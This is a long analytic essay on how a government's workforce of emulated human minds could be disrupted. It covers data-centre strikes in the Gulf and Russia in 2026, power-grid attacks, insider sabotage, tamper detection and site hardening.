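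Housing minds together saves money only until the local grid has no more power to sell, so the owner of a thousand expensive minds would have to spread them out regardless of speed. The incentive to house them together is stronger for cheap minds, since a government watching its budget would probably put all thousand in one building. But no physical limit would stop it from paying for ten smaller buildings if it thought the extra safety was worth the money.

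### A continent of slow minds and a building of fast ones

A government could run 1,000 emulated engineers at 5x, spread over 23 sites in a country as wide as the United States. Each engineer's chips would be in one building, well inside the 4 km limit. Two engineers on opposite coasts would hear each other's answers with a delay of 0.2 to 0.3 subjective seconds, a little worse than on a good video call. They could hold a design meeting every morning, and the team would do five years of work in one calendar year. The government would lose only the savings from larger sites, so speed does not force this workforce's hardware together.

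Now suppose that, on much better hardware, the government runs ten engineers at 1,000x, working together on one difficult piece of guidance software. In a building 200 metres long, a question and its answer take at most 2 microseconds to travel through the cable, or 0.002 subjective seconds. If the government moves five of the engineers to a second site 1,000 km away, an engineer who asks a distant colleague sixty questions spends ten subjective minutes waiting for signals. The two groups would soon start working separately and sending each other reports. For a task that depends on constant discussion, the government would have to keep all ten within about 20 km of each other, and each mind would still have to fit in a single building.

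Even then, the limit on distance applies only within a team. A government with fifty such teams on unrelated projects could put each in a different town, because a radar group rarely needs a quick answer from a submarine group. The speed of light forces minds together only if they are very fast and need to talk constantly. If a government puts a whole workforce running at 5x human speed in one place, it does so to save money.

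## What missile and drone strikes do to data centres

The fragility argument requires an enemy that can damage an emulation workforce's data centres, however many there are. Until 2026 there was little evidence about what such damage would look like. On 1 March that year, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes this as the first physical attack on the public cloud, the computers that firms such as Amazon rent out over the internet. In October, Ukrainian drones hit five data centres in Russia. Repairs take months, but most of the customers' data survived, and many customers could carry on with computers elsewhere, which an emulation workforce might not have.

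### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon divides its data centres in each region into *availability zones*. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so a service running in two zones can survive the loss of one. The drones struck two of the UAE region's three zones before sunrise. In Bahrain, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third data centre, and one zone there had a long power cut.

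About 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region stopped working properly, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Amazon at first attributed the problems to power and connectivity, and later confirmed that drones had struck its data centres. It advised customers in the Middle East to back up critical data and move their work to other regions.

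Iranian drones struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again in April (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). On 15 September, more than six months after the first attack, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in one particular UAE zone or only in Bahrain, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The Bahrain damage covered several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", so a customer who had spread copies across Bahrain could still lose them all.

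The second strike probably did much of this, since debris in March had cut power to only one Bahrain zone. A site that takes half a year to repair can be attacked again before it is working. In the UAE, Amazon had not finished recovering data from the other two zones by mid-September, even though the March drones had struck only two of the three.

*Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an October analysis by Connor Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions. They did this by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

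### Kyiv, then Yandex

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in mid-September, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment cited in NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). On 25 September, Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup. The next day they hit another Kyiv office building, which housed a data centre of the company Cosmonova.

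Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported that after the two attacks, Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites, while Cosmonova had to shut down, which interrupted the broadcasts of several television channels. Cosmonova's building may have suffered more damage, but Datagroup could not have kept running without its backup sites. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reported that the attacks also cut off about 100,000 households and that Ukrainian firms were moving data abroad.

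Ukraine called its October strikes a response to these attacks. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives the dates of all five. The first three hit Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as cloud, payment and taxi services.

| Date in October 2026 | Place | Owner | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | whole site shut down |
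| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | several modules out of action |
| 11 | Vladimir region | Yandex | whole site shut down |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | damage undisclosed |
| 18 | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | damage undisclosed |

Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on its network fell to about 70% of normal and that the company moved the site's work to its other data centres. It warned customers that they might not be able to start new machines. The third strike was much worse. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* explains that Yandex had regularly practised losing one of its six data centres by switching it off and shifting its load to the other five, but had not prepared to lose two and part of a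 third. The cloud service went into emergency mode, which an industry analyst took to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity, and the company told customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

Losing a second site does much more damage than losing the first, because Yandex's spare capacity covers the loss of only one. If its six sites were equally large, Yandex would have to leave a sixth of its total capacity free to survive the loss of any one, so its normal load would be five sixths. The other five sites could carry that whole load if one closed. If two closed, the remaining four would have only four fifths of the capacity Yandex needs, and if three closed, the rest would have three fifths. These figures are rough because the real sites differ in size.

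Taxis, payments, email and deliveries failed across Russia, and people in several neighbouring countries also had problems. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists an airport's website and glucose monitoring for people with diabetes among the affected services. Yandex had not restored normal operation by 12 October, and the Associated Press was still reporting disruption ten days later.

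The damaged equipment will take much longer to replace. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an estimate by the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, and most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years. These are forecasts, but Amazon's experience in the Gulf makes six months look reasonable. Russia has trouble buying the best foreign chips, so its delays may be longer than those of a country that makes its own.

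On 10 November, Yandex said that it had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud but could not recover the other 2.84%, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. The company did not disclose the amount of data lost or the number of customers affected, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) used an earlier company report to put the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. That is enough to store about 50 minds at the high estimate of 2 petabytes each.

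The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Sberbank site as still under construction. If so, the strike disrupted few services in use, but it may have delayed the bank's plans. A growing emulation workforce would be exposed to the same kind of delay, since its owner might be counting on next year's data centre for most of next year's research.

### Blast, fire, water and lost power

Amazon reported structural damage to its buildings in the Gulf, but much of the trouble came after the impact. Debris started fires, and fire suppression systems put water into rooms full of electronics. Local fire crews shut off the mains power and the generators while they worked, so even undamaged computers shut down.

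Any of these would stop an emulation at once, but the recovery times differ. If the building has only lost power, the owner can restart the minds once the supply is safe. Wet or sooty machines need inspection and cleaning, and some may fail later. If fire or blast has destroyed the chips, the owner has to buy new ones, and a large order of AI chips could easily take longer than repairing the roof.

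Of the hardware hit in these attacks, Yandex's three supercomputers are the most similar to what an emulation would use, because the company trains AI models on them. Two were at Sasovo and one was in the Vladimir region, and all three went out of service. In mid-October, four computing specialists told the Russian science outlet T-invariant that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage, in an article Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The sites draw in outside air for cooling, so the specialists thought smoke might have reached computers that the fire didn't. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board, and other products of a fire corrode its metal. By their account, cleaning might take months and replacing Nvidia chips might take years.

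Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. Yandex had an interest in reassuring its customers and investors, and a few days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. But Yandex had the machines, while the specialists seem to have been reasoning from the design of the cooling system. Its account is probably right about the main point, though it could have called the machines "unharmed" even if they needed some cleaning and a few parts had failed.

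Even so, the supercomputers were not working. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes a Yandex statement of 26 October that still referred to when the machines would be "brought back online". Russia's most powerful publicly known supercomputer was therefore idle at least two weeks after the last Yandex strike, though apparently undamaged. An emulated engineer running at five times human speed would have missed at least two and a half months of work in that time.

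A heavier attack may do more harm than these cases suggest. Drones did the damage in the Gulf and in Russia, and a large missile usually carries far more explosive, so it could destroy more of the chips instead of leaving them dirty, wet or without power.

### Large, fixed and interconnected

Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that data centres are so exposed because of their size, fixed locations and integrated systems. He adds that they are hard to replace because building them takes so much money and labour.

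Data centres have averaged about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), and those for advanced AI can be much larger. Martin's most extreme example is Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus that Iran has threatened by name. The original plan was for a campus of ten square miles, which would be impossible to hide and difficult to defend in full. The UAE has reportedly been revising the project since the attacks.

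But a large site is also harder to shut down completely. Yandex's Kaluga campus covers 1.4 million square feet and can draw 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. It lost several modules but kept the rest, while the drones shut down Sasovo and the Vladimir site entirely. Three sites are too few to prove a rule, but they are some evidence that one strike on a campus with ten separate halls, each with its own power and cooling, would stop only one or two of them.

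Martin's second reason is that a data centre has a fixed location. Unlike aircraft, it cannot be moved when an attack seems likely, and not every place is suitable for a replacement. Yandex has since announced that it moved its supercomputers, which shows that the computers can be moved. The cables, transformers and cooling plant have to stay behind, so the owner needs a second building with enough of all three. On the high estimate, one emulated mind needs 20,000 chips, or 2,500 servers with the usual eight chips each, and draws 28 megawatts. A government short of computing capacity would probably have already filled any spare building of that size with more emulations.

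The parts of a site depend on each other, so a failure in one can stop the others. In the Gulf, fire crews cut the electricity, which shut down computers regardless of how far they were from the flames. Redundant equipment helps only if it is far enough away to escape the same fire. Even separate availability zones did not protect customers whose data was only in Bahrain.

### Moving the work elsewhere

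Strikes would have almost the same physical effects on a data centre running emulations, since emulations would run on similar chips in similar buildings. An emulation's saved state is a very large file and could be lost in the same way as customer data, but recovery would be different.

Amazon's customers recovered because the company had data centres on other continents and an ordinary website can run on almost any server. But on the high estimate, a thousand emulated researchers would occupy half the world's AI chips. If a third of those chips stopped working, there would be little chance of replacing them, even if the government took over every commercial AI cluster in the country.

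The spare chips would also have to be close together. A website can run on servers split between Frankfurt and Ohio, but the chips running one emulation at 5x human speed have to be within 4 to 40 km of each other. Twenty thousand idle chips spread across forty data centres in different cities would be useless for running it. The limit is looser at human speed, so an owner might be able to keep some emulated researchers running by slowing them down.

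Partial damage is a problem for the same reason. If a tenth of the chips running one mind fail, the rest no longer have enough memory to hold it, so the mind can't continue at reduced capacity as a shopping site can when it loses a tenth of its servers. A campus the size of Amazon's New Carlisle site, with room for about 44 minds of this size, could pause four or five and give their chips to the others. Kaluga's 63 megawatts would support only two, and serious damage to a few modules might stop both.

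On the low estimate, each researcher needs only 15 chips and 21 kilowatts, and almost all of these problems disappear. One mind fits on two servers, so the owner could restart a team of a thousand on 15,000 chips borrowed from ordinary AI companies. Kaluga could power 3,000 researchers. Losing Kaluga would be a serious blow, but the workforce could recover about as quickly as Datagroup did in Kyiv if suitable chips were available and the saved states were stored elsewhere.

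The owner of expensive emulations could copy Yandex and keep some capacity free. If a government wanted to keep all of its thousand researchers running after losing one of six equal sites, it would need enough hardware for 1,200. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the spare hardware would cost about $70 billion a year. The government would also be tempted to run 200 more researchers on it, especially in an arms race, and would then have no reserve when it lost a site.

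Without a reserve, the loss is proportional to the damage. If an attack as bad as the one on Yandex disabled a third of an emulation workforce's running capacity, and the owner needed six months to replace it, the government would lose a sixth of that year's research. This is a lot, but much less than the phrase "a few big bombs" might suggest. This estimate also assumes that the enemy does not attack again in those six months, which looks optimistic given the events in Bahrain.

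### A more attractive target, farther away

Nobody attacked these data centres to stop a particular research project. The RUSI commentary argues that Iran deliberately aimed at the UAE sites but probably did not know whether the American or Israeli armed forces used them. It suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs, cause disruption and perhaps find out what the sites did for its enemies. Russia gave a military reason, saying that Ukrainian data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces".

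An enemy would have a clearer reason to attack a data centre full of emulated weapons designers, and fewer legal doubts about doing so. According to the RUSI commentary, a data centre that the armed forces own or operate is a lawful target, but one that mixes military and civilian work raises difficult questions about harm to civilians. A government that kept its emulations in a civilian cloud would gain some legal protection for them but would put its citizens' banking and email at greater risk.

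In other ways, the 2026 cases were easy for the attacker. Iran is just across the Gulf from the UAE and Bahrain, and an analyst at Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia did not have enough air defence to cover such a large country. An emulation owner with only a few vital sites could concentrate its defences around them, or build the sites thousands of kilometres from any enemy. We also cannot infer from the successful strikes how often such attacks fail, because a list of damaged buildings leaves out the drones that never arrived.

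The attackers were also already at war. Iran's security chief has warned that data centres and undersea cables will be targets if the fighting in the Gulf resumes, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has much reason to spare the other's. A rival still at peace with the emulations' owner would have to start a war to bomb them. It might do so if it expected to be helpless a year later, but it would be fighting a country that might already have done several extra years of weapons research.

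## Power cuts and sabotage

An enemy can stop an emulation workforce without damaging its building, by cutting the electricity or tampering with the machines. A power cut usually only interrupts the work, and the emulations resume when the supply returns. Sabotage can destroy chips, saved states or results, and the owner may not find out for months. Even without an enemy, power problems are the most common cause of serious data-centre outages, according to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026).

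### From the grid to the chips

If the grid or the site's substation fails, the batteries only have to carry the load until the diesel generators are running. *UPS and Battery Systems*, a guide from the equipment vendor Introl, allows 10 to 20 seconds for this, but Introl's *Backup Power Strategy for AI* allows up to several minutes. The largest operators install only one or two minutes of battery power, while financial firms often have ten to fifteen. The main industry standards let the owner decide how many minutes to install, as jasonagee explains in *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*.

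Diesel generators can power a data centre for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, while Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* says sites usually store enough for about 48 hours. Enchanted Rock sells a competing kind of backup and has an interest in making diesel look bad, but its figure for fuel use, 73 gallons per megawatt-hour, is reasonable because it implies that the engines turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity.

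At that rate, powering one mind in the high case, at 28 megawatts, would take 49,000 gallons a day. A site with 44 such minds would need a tanker load about every five minutes. The full team of 1,000 would need roughly three tenths as much fuel as the United States uses in diesel and heating oil. It would also need more generators than Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, has permitted for all its data centres (over 10,500, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts). In the low case, the whole team would draw 21 megawatts and need about five tankers a day.

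Generators also break down. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, finds that a single well-maintained diesel generator has only an 80% chance of running through a two-week outage. A 28-megawatt mind would need twelve generators of 2.5 megawatts each. If they fail independently and nobody repairs them, the chance that all twelve last two weeks is 0.8¹², or about 7%. With eighteen generators, the chance that at least twelve last two weeks is 95%.

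The spares help only if every generator can supply every hall. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* finds that generators on a shared network have at least a 93% chance of powering all the buildings for two weeks, compared with at most 20% when each generator is tied to a single building.

### What a cut does to a running emulation

An emulation survives a power cut only if its state has been saved. With enough warning, the software stops the simulation, writes the emulation's state to storage drives and shuts the machines down. When the power returns, the emulation resumes where it stopped and can tell that time has passed only by looking at a clock. If the power fails without warning, the emulation restarts from its last saved state and loses everything since then.

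One or two minutes of battery power might be just enough to save a mind. On the high estimate, a mind's 2 petabytes are spread over 2,500 servers, or 800 gigabytes each. A server that writes 10 gigabytes a second to its own drives needs 80 seconds to save its share. All 2,500 have to finish, because a file with a missing piece may be useless, and the batteries must keep the cooling running in the meantime. Introl advises owners of AI systems to allow for an orderly shutdown when choosing batteries, because a long training job can lose hours of progress in even a brief power cut.

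Anyone who can afford to run the emulation can also afford more battery power. Latitude Media cites a price of about $1,300 per kilowatt for batteries that can supply power for four hours. For 28 megawatts, that comes to $36 million, about a tenth of one year's rent for the chips.

In any outage longer than a few hours, the owner loses more work to downtime than to erased memories. If 1,000 engineers run at five times human speed and the owner saves their states every hour, a sudden power cut erases at most five subjective hours of each engineer's work. If the power stays off for six hours, each engineer also misses thirty subjective hours of work. Over 27 days, the team would miss about 370 engineer-years.

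### How long attacks on electricity last

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. It was the first time hackers had blacked out part of a country's grid. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Both times, engineers restored power by operating the switches by hand. A data centre with working generators and a full fuel tank would have kept running through either blackout.

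Missiles and drones have done far more damage. Russia has begun a new campaign against Ukraine's electricity, heating and gas systems every autumn since October 2022, according to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). On the night of 13 October 2026, strikes significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to President Zelensky. The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, advised businesses and households to get their own sources of power. The year's biggest attack on Ukraine's energy system followed in early November, according to *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant* (Culverwell, 2026).

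The outages last so long partly because Russia strikes again and damages equipment before crews can finish repairs (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*). Ukraine's energy minister also accuses Russia of attacking the crews (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). Ukrenergo extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for 4 December, more than seven weeks after the October attack.

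Large transformers also take a long time to replace. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and few utilities keep many spares. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average American wait at 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. Data centres add to the demand. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, points out that every additional megawatt of computing needs substations and high-voltage lines made from the same scarce materials.

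But repairing a substation can take much longer than the blackout lasts. After a 2013 sniper attack on a Californian substation, repairs took 27 days, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity around the damage. An owner can also buy spare transformers in advance. A large one costs several million dollars, about a week's rent for the chips that run one expensive mind. Russia, whose power plants are under attack, is making similar preparations with mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment, as Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*.

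A government at war could also give its emulations priority for electricity over other users. This would be easy for a team that draws 21 megawatts, but a team that draws 28 gigawatts would need more power than all of Ukraine, where demand peaks at around 18 gigawatts in winter.

### Generating electricity on site

An owner who cannot rely on the grid can build a power plant next to the data centre, so that the centre no longer depends on distant power stations and hundreds of kilometres of exposed lines. Some operators are already building their own substations to protect against supply-chain threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

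Natural gas is an obvious choice because turbines are built to run for long periods. NREL recommends assuming that a large gas turbine runs for 3,250 hours on average before it fails, compared with 1,100 hours for a diesel generator. In another report, NREL estimates that gas generators survive 97.3% of American grid outages and diesel generators 94.7%. These figures cover ordinary breakdowns and outages, but an enemy can attack the plant or the pipeline that feeds it, and Russia has attacked Ukraine's gas system. The owner could store liquid fuel, but a large site would soon have the same problem with tankers.

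A nuclear reactor needs new fuel only every year or two. An enemy can threaten a nuclear plant's output without hitting the reactor, as Russia did in Ukraine in November when it struck a substation that a plant there depended on. A direct cable from the plant to the data centre would avoid this weakness, but the reactor would still need power for its cooling pumps, and its operators might shut it down as a precaution during an attack. The danger of releasing radiation might deter some enemies from attacking a nuclear plant, a protection gas plants lack.

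Solar panels need no fuel, and one missile can hit only a small part of a large field. But panels produce perhaps a quarter of their rated power on average. One emulation with high power needs would need batteries for the night and about 110 megawatts of panels, which would cover two or three square kilometres.

On-site generation therefore gives real protection against a failure of the national grid. It also helps against a direct attack if the owner can defend one site better than a network of lines and substations. A government with good air defences probably can, but if the generators' fuel arrives by pipeline, the pipeline is another long, exposed supply line.

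### Insiders, control systems and parts

In 2014 Anders Sandberg wrote that anyone with access to the system running emulations could erase or change them, and could copy them without detection. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes the passage to show how much emulations would depend on other people. Such access would also be a military weakness, since a technician with the right password could do as much harm as a missile.

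Known physical sabotage of data centres is rare. Mission Critical's *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space* counts only five reported cases of sabotage or theft of equipment between 2006 and 2016. This is weak evidence of safety, because operators have little reason to publicise them and few data centres then held anything a hostile state would start a war over.

Emulations could be insiders too. If a foreign service had recruited the engineer before her scan, every copy of her would begin with the same loyalties. The usual rule that two people must approve a dangerous change would give no protection if both were copies of her. An owner should therefore want at least one approver to be a human or a copy of somebody else.

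A data centre's power, cooling and door locks also depend on computers. The World Economic Forum (2026) warns that a hacker could misuse any of these systems and recommends monitoring them even once they are secured. Hackers could in principle overheat the chips or expose them to power surges, though FTI Consulting knows of no reported case at a data centre (*The Hidden Risk for Data Centers That No One is Talking About*). Past attacks suggest that hacking interrupts power for hours, while explosives can interrupt it for weeks or months.

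Compromised parts are harder to deal with, since they may already be inside the building when it opens. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Open Philanthropy in the August 2015 conversation that computers contain many smaller, older computers that nobody has rigorously rebuilt to resist modern attacks. He believed secure hardware would have to be redesigned from scratch.

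The owner also cannot rely on any single check. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for devices that connect to the brain, notes that an intruder with a stolen credential can forge the reports meant to prove that a device's built-in software is genuine. The review recommends several layers of defence. For an emulation owner, these might include buying chips from more than one supplier and testing them on machines not connected to the main site.

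### Stuxnet and damage that nobody noticed

The best-known case of quiet sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm made the centrifuges run at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the machines seemed to be failing for ordinary reasons.

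A Belarusian security company discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, but Symantec, another security company, later found an older version that had been in circulation by November 2007. Iran had already replaced many broken centrifuges by the time the worm was discovered. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

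Experts disagree about how long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the same period and that the worm had done little lasting harm. The officials were judging their own side's operation, whereas Barzashka relied on data from international inspectors, so a delay of months is easier to defend than a delay of two years.

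The worm also made the Iranians doubt their instruments. According to Sanger, they stationed people in the plant to report by radio what they saw. This would work less well for an owner of emulations, because a person next to a rack can see that it is running but not whether the emulations on it are thinking properly.

### Results the owner cannot trust

The owner notices a power cut within a minute, and the emulated engineers' earlier work is still good. If a saboteur corrupts the work of 1,000 engineers running at five times human speed for three months without anyone noticing, 1,250 engineer-years of results are suspect. The owner then has to find out which results are false and what other work relies on them, which may include a missile that has already been built.

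Tampering with the minds would be worse still. A small change that made an engineer less careful could pass into every copy made from her file, leaving her no unaffected copy to compare herself with. Backups made after the change would contain it too, so the owner would have to restore an older one and lose everything the engineer had learned since.

Controlling an emulated mind is much harder than damaging it. An early saboteur would probably understand the brain no better than the laboratory that copied it, and so would not know which synapses to alter to plant a particular false belief. A crude change might make an emulated engineer confused or ill, and her colleagues would notice. It would be easier to alter the data she works with, such as the measured strength of an alloy, which could mislead her even if her mind were healthy.

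Two checks could reveal tampering. The owner can compute a digital fingerprint of the original scan and the emulation software, store it offline, and regularly check the files in use against it. Fingerprints do not work for a running mind, because it changes whenever it learns something. To check a running mind, the owner can start a fresh copy from the original scan on separate hardware, give both versions problems with known answers, and treat a sudden gap in ability as a warning.

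Running the same saved state twice with identical inputs is a stricter test, but it needs special software. Ordinary parallel computers can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the last digits. In a brain simulation, these differences may grow until two runs produce different thoughts even though nobody has tampered with either. Software that always adds in the same order avoids this but runs more slowly.

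The owner can also have trusted people or independent machines repeat a random sample of the work. If a saboteur has corrupted a share *f* of the results and the checkers repeat *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one false result = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the results are corrupted, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.1% are corrupted, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. A random sample would probably miss a saboteur's change to a single crucial number, so the owner should repeat every result on which a weapon depends. Physical tests help because corrupted files don't change how a warhead behaves, but a government that insists on them gives up part of the speed advantage.

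Using two different versions of the emulation software would make hidden damage easier to spot, since one flaw would be unlikely to affect both in the same way. Eckersley called it an open question whether such diversity is safer overall. A single system can be very hard to break into if its owner spends enough on it, but an intruder who gets in can compromise everything at once, which for a workforce made of copies could mean every researcher the government has.

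### Eckersley and Sandberg on stolen processor time

An intruder might prefer to use the computers rather than disable them, and this is the danger that Eckersley and Sandberg worried about. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time from theft, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if owners cannot.

Theft matters so much because an emulation can copy itself. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley explains that a human billionaire needs managerial skill to turn money into a working organisation. An emulation could instead make more copies of itself, all with the same goal, so 1,000 times the resources might give it 1,000 times the capacity. Stolen computers would therefore give the thief a workforce almost immediately and deprive the owner of one. Eckersley also thought that groups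 of emulations that feared each other might have a reason to attack first.

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open research and open software would make emulation safer if owners can secure their computers, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively think that computers can be secured, so they recommend open development. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives a basic reason to doubt this, which is that a defender has to look for every flaw in a system while an attacker can use any one the defender has missed. Eckersley also believes that hardware needs rebuilding from the ground up, which suggests that the pair's optimism depends on work that nobody had done by 2015.

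How easily a thief could run an emulation depends on how much hardware it needs. On the high estimate, the thief would need 20,000 chips close together, and their owner would probably notice 28 megawatts of unauthorised computing. Thousands of hijacked laptops would not work because the connections between them are too slow. On the low estimate, an emulation fits on two servers, which a thief could hide in almost any data centre. The emulations that need the least hardware would therefore be the easiest to run on stolen machines, as well as the hardest to stop with bombs or power cuts.

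## Hardening a site against attack

Hardening means making one site harder to damage, for example by burying it or defending it against aircraft and drones. It differs from dispersal, which spreads the hardware over many sites so that losing one matters less, and from concealment, which keeps the enemy from finding the hardware. Hardening matters most to an owner who keeps many minds in one building, either because the minds run very fast or because one building is cheaper. It can protect chips and saved states very well, but running emulations less well, because a running site has to release its heat somewhere and an enemy can bomb that place.

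### Walls, compartments and shielding

Blast-resistant walls and nets work best against small warheads. The Shahed-type drones that Iran and Russia use carry roughly 50 kg of explosive, and a large cruise missile carries about 450 kg. Close to an explosion, blast pressure falls steeply with distance, so a net or outer wall that detonates a drone several metres from a data hall can save the hall. The same net or wall would do little against a ballistic missile arriving at several times the speed of sound.

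Compartments limit the damage after a hit. In the Gulf, fire, water and the loss of power did much of the harm. Fire-resistant walls, drains, and a separate air supply and power switch for each hall could confine most of that harm to one hall. The Russian cloud company RuVDS runs a data centre in a former Soviet military bunker near Moscow, where massive metal doors seal the compartments off from each other, according to ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026).

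The owner of expensive emulations would have to keep each mind within a single hall to limit how many a fire could stop. Suppose a site runs 44 minds in ten halls. With each mind confined to one hall, a fire in one hall stops four or five of them. If every mind has servers in all ten halls, the same fire stops all 44 until the owner regroups the surviving machines.

Shielding protects against an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground. In 1962 an American test 400 km above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Splitting Infinity's blog post *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that such weapons do most of their damage by destroying high-voltage transformers. It recommends making more transformers and suggests Faraday cages, metal enclosures that keep out electric fields, for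 other critical systems. Spare transformers help against the slow part of the pulse, which drives currents through long power lines. The fast part can damage electronics directly, so an emulation owner would also want a Faraday cage, with a filter on every metal cable that enters it. Few enemies would risk a nuclear war to disable a data centre, so most owners should probably pay for drone defence first.

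### The new plans in the UAE and Russia

The United Arab Emirates is redesigning the largest project so far, a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 11 September 2026) that officials would probably split the campus among several sites. They are considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

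The 1-gigawatt first phase, Stargate UAE, will continue on its original site with some changes. Two of Reuters' sources said the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked in the war. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the complex. The owners can still add interceptors and concrete to the half-finished building, but they can no longer put it underground.

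Reuters relied on six anonymous sources and could not find out how the changes would affect cost or timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

In late October, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centres, which it divides into three categories, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The top category covers strategic sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, and the ministry wants new ones built underground or in bunkers. The other two cover regional or industry-wide systems and ordinary corporate data centres. The ministry also recommends that owners of existing sites make them less visible from the air and surround them with layers of defence, including electronic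 warfare equipment, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Some operators have already put up anti-drone nets.

An emulation workforce might not qualify for the top category. If a thousand emulated weapons designers stopped for a week, every ministry would keep working, and the loss would show only when a weapon arrived late. To protect its research, a government would need to rank sites by how long the lost work would take to replace.

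Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, is discussing an underground data centre with the mining company Nornickel. In Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026), a source at Rostelecom described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after keeping copies of data at a backup site and spreading services over several places. Other sources said burial could protect against drones and "certain missile strikes".

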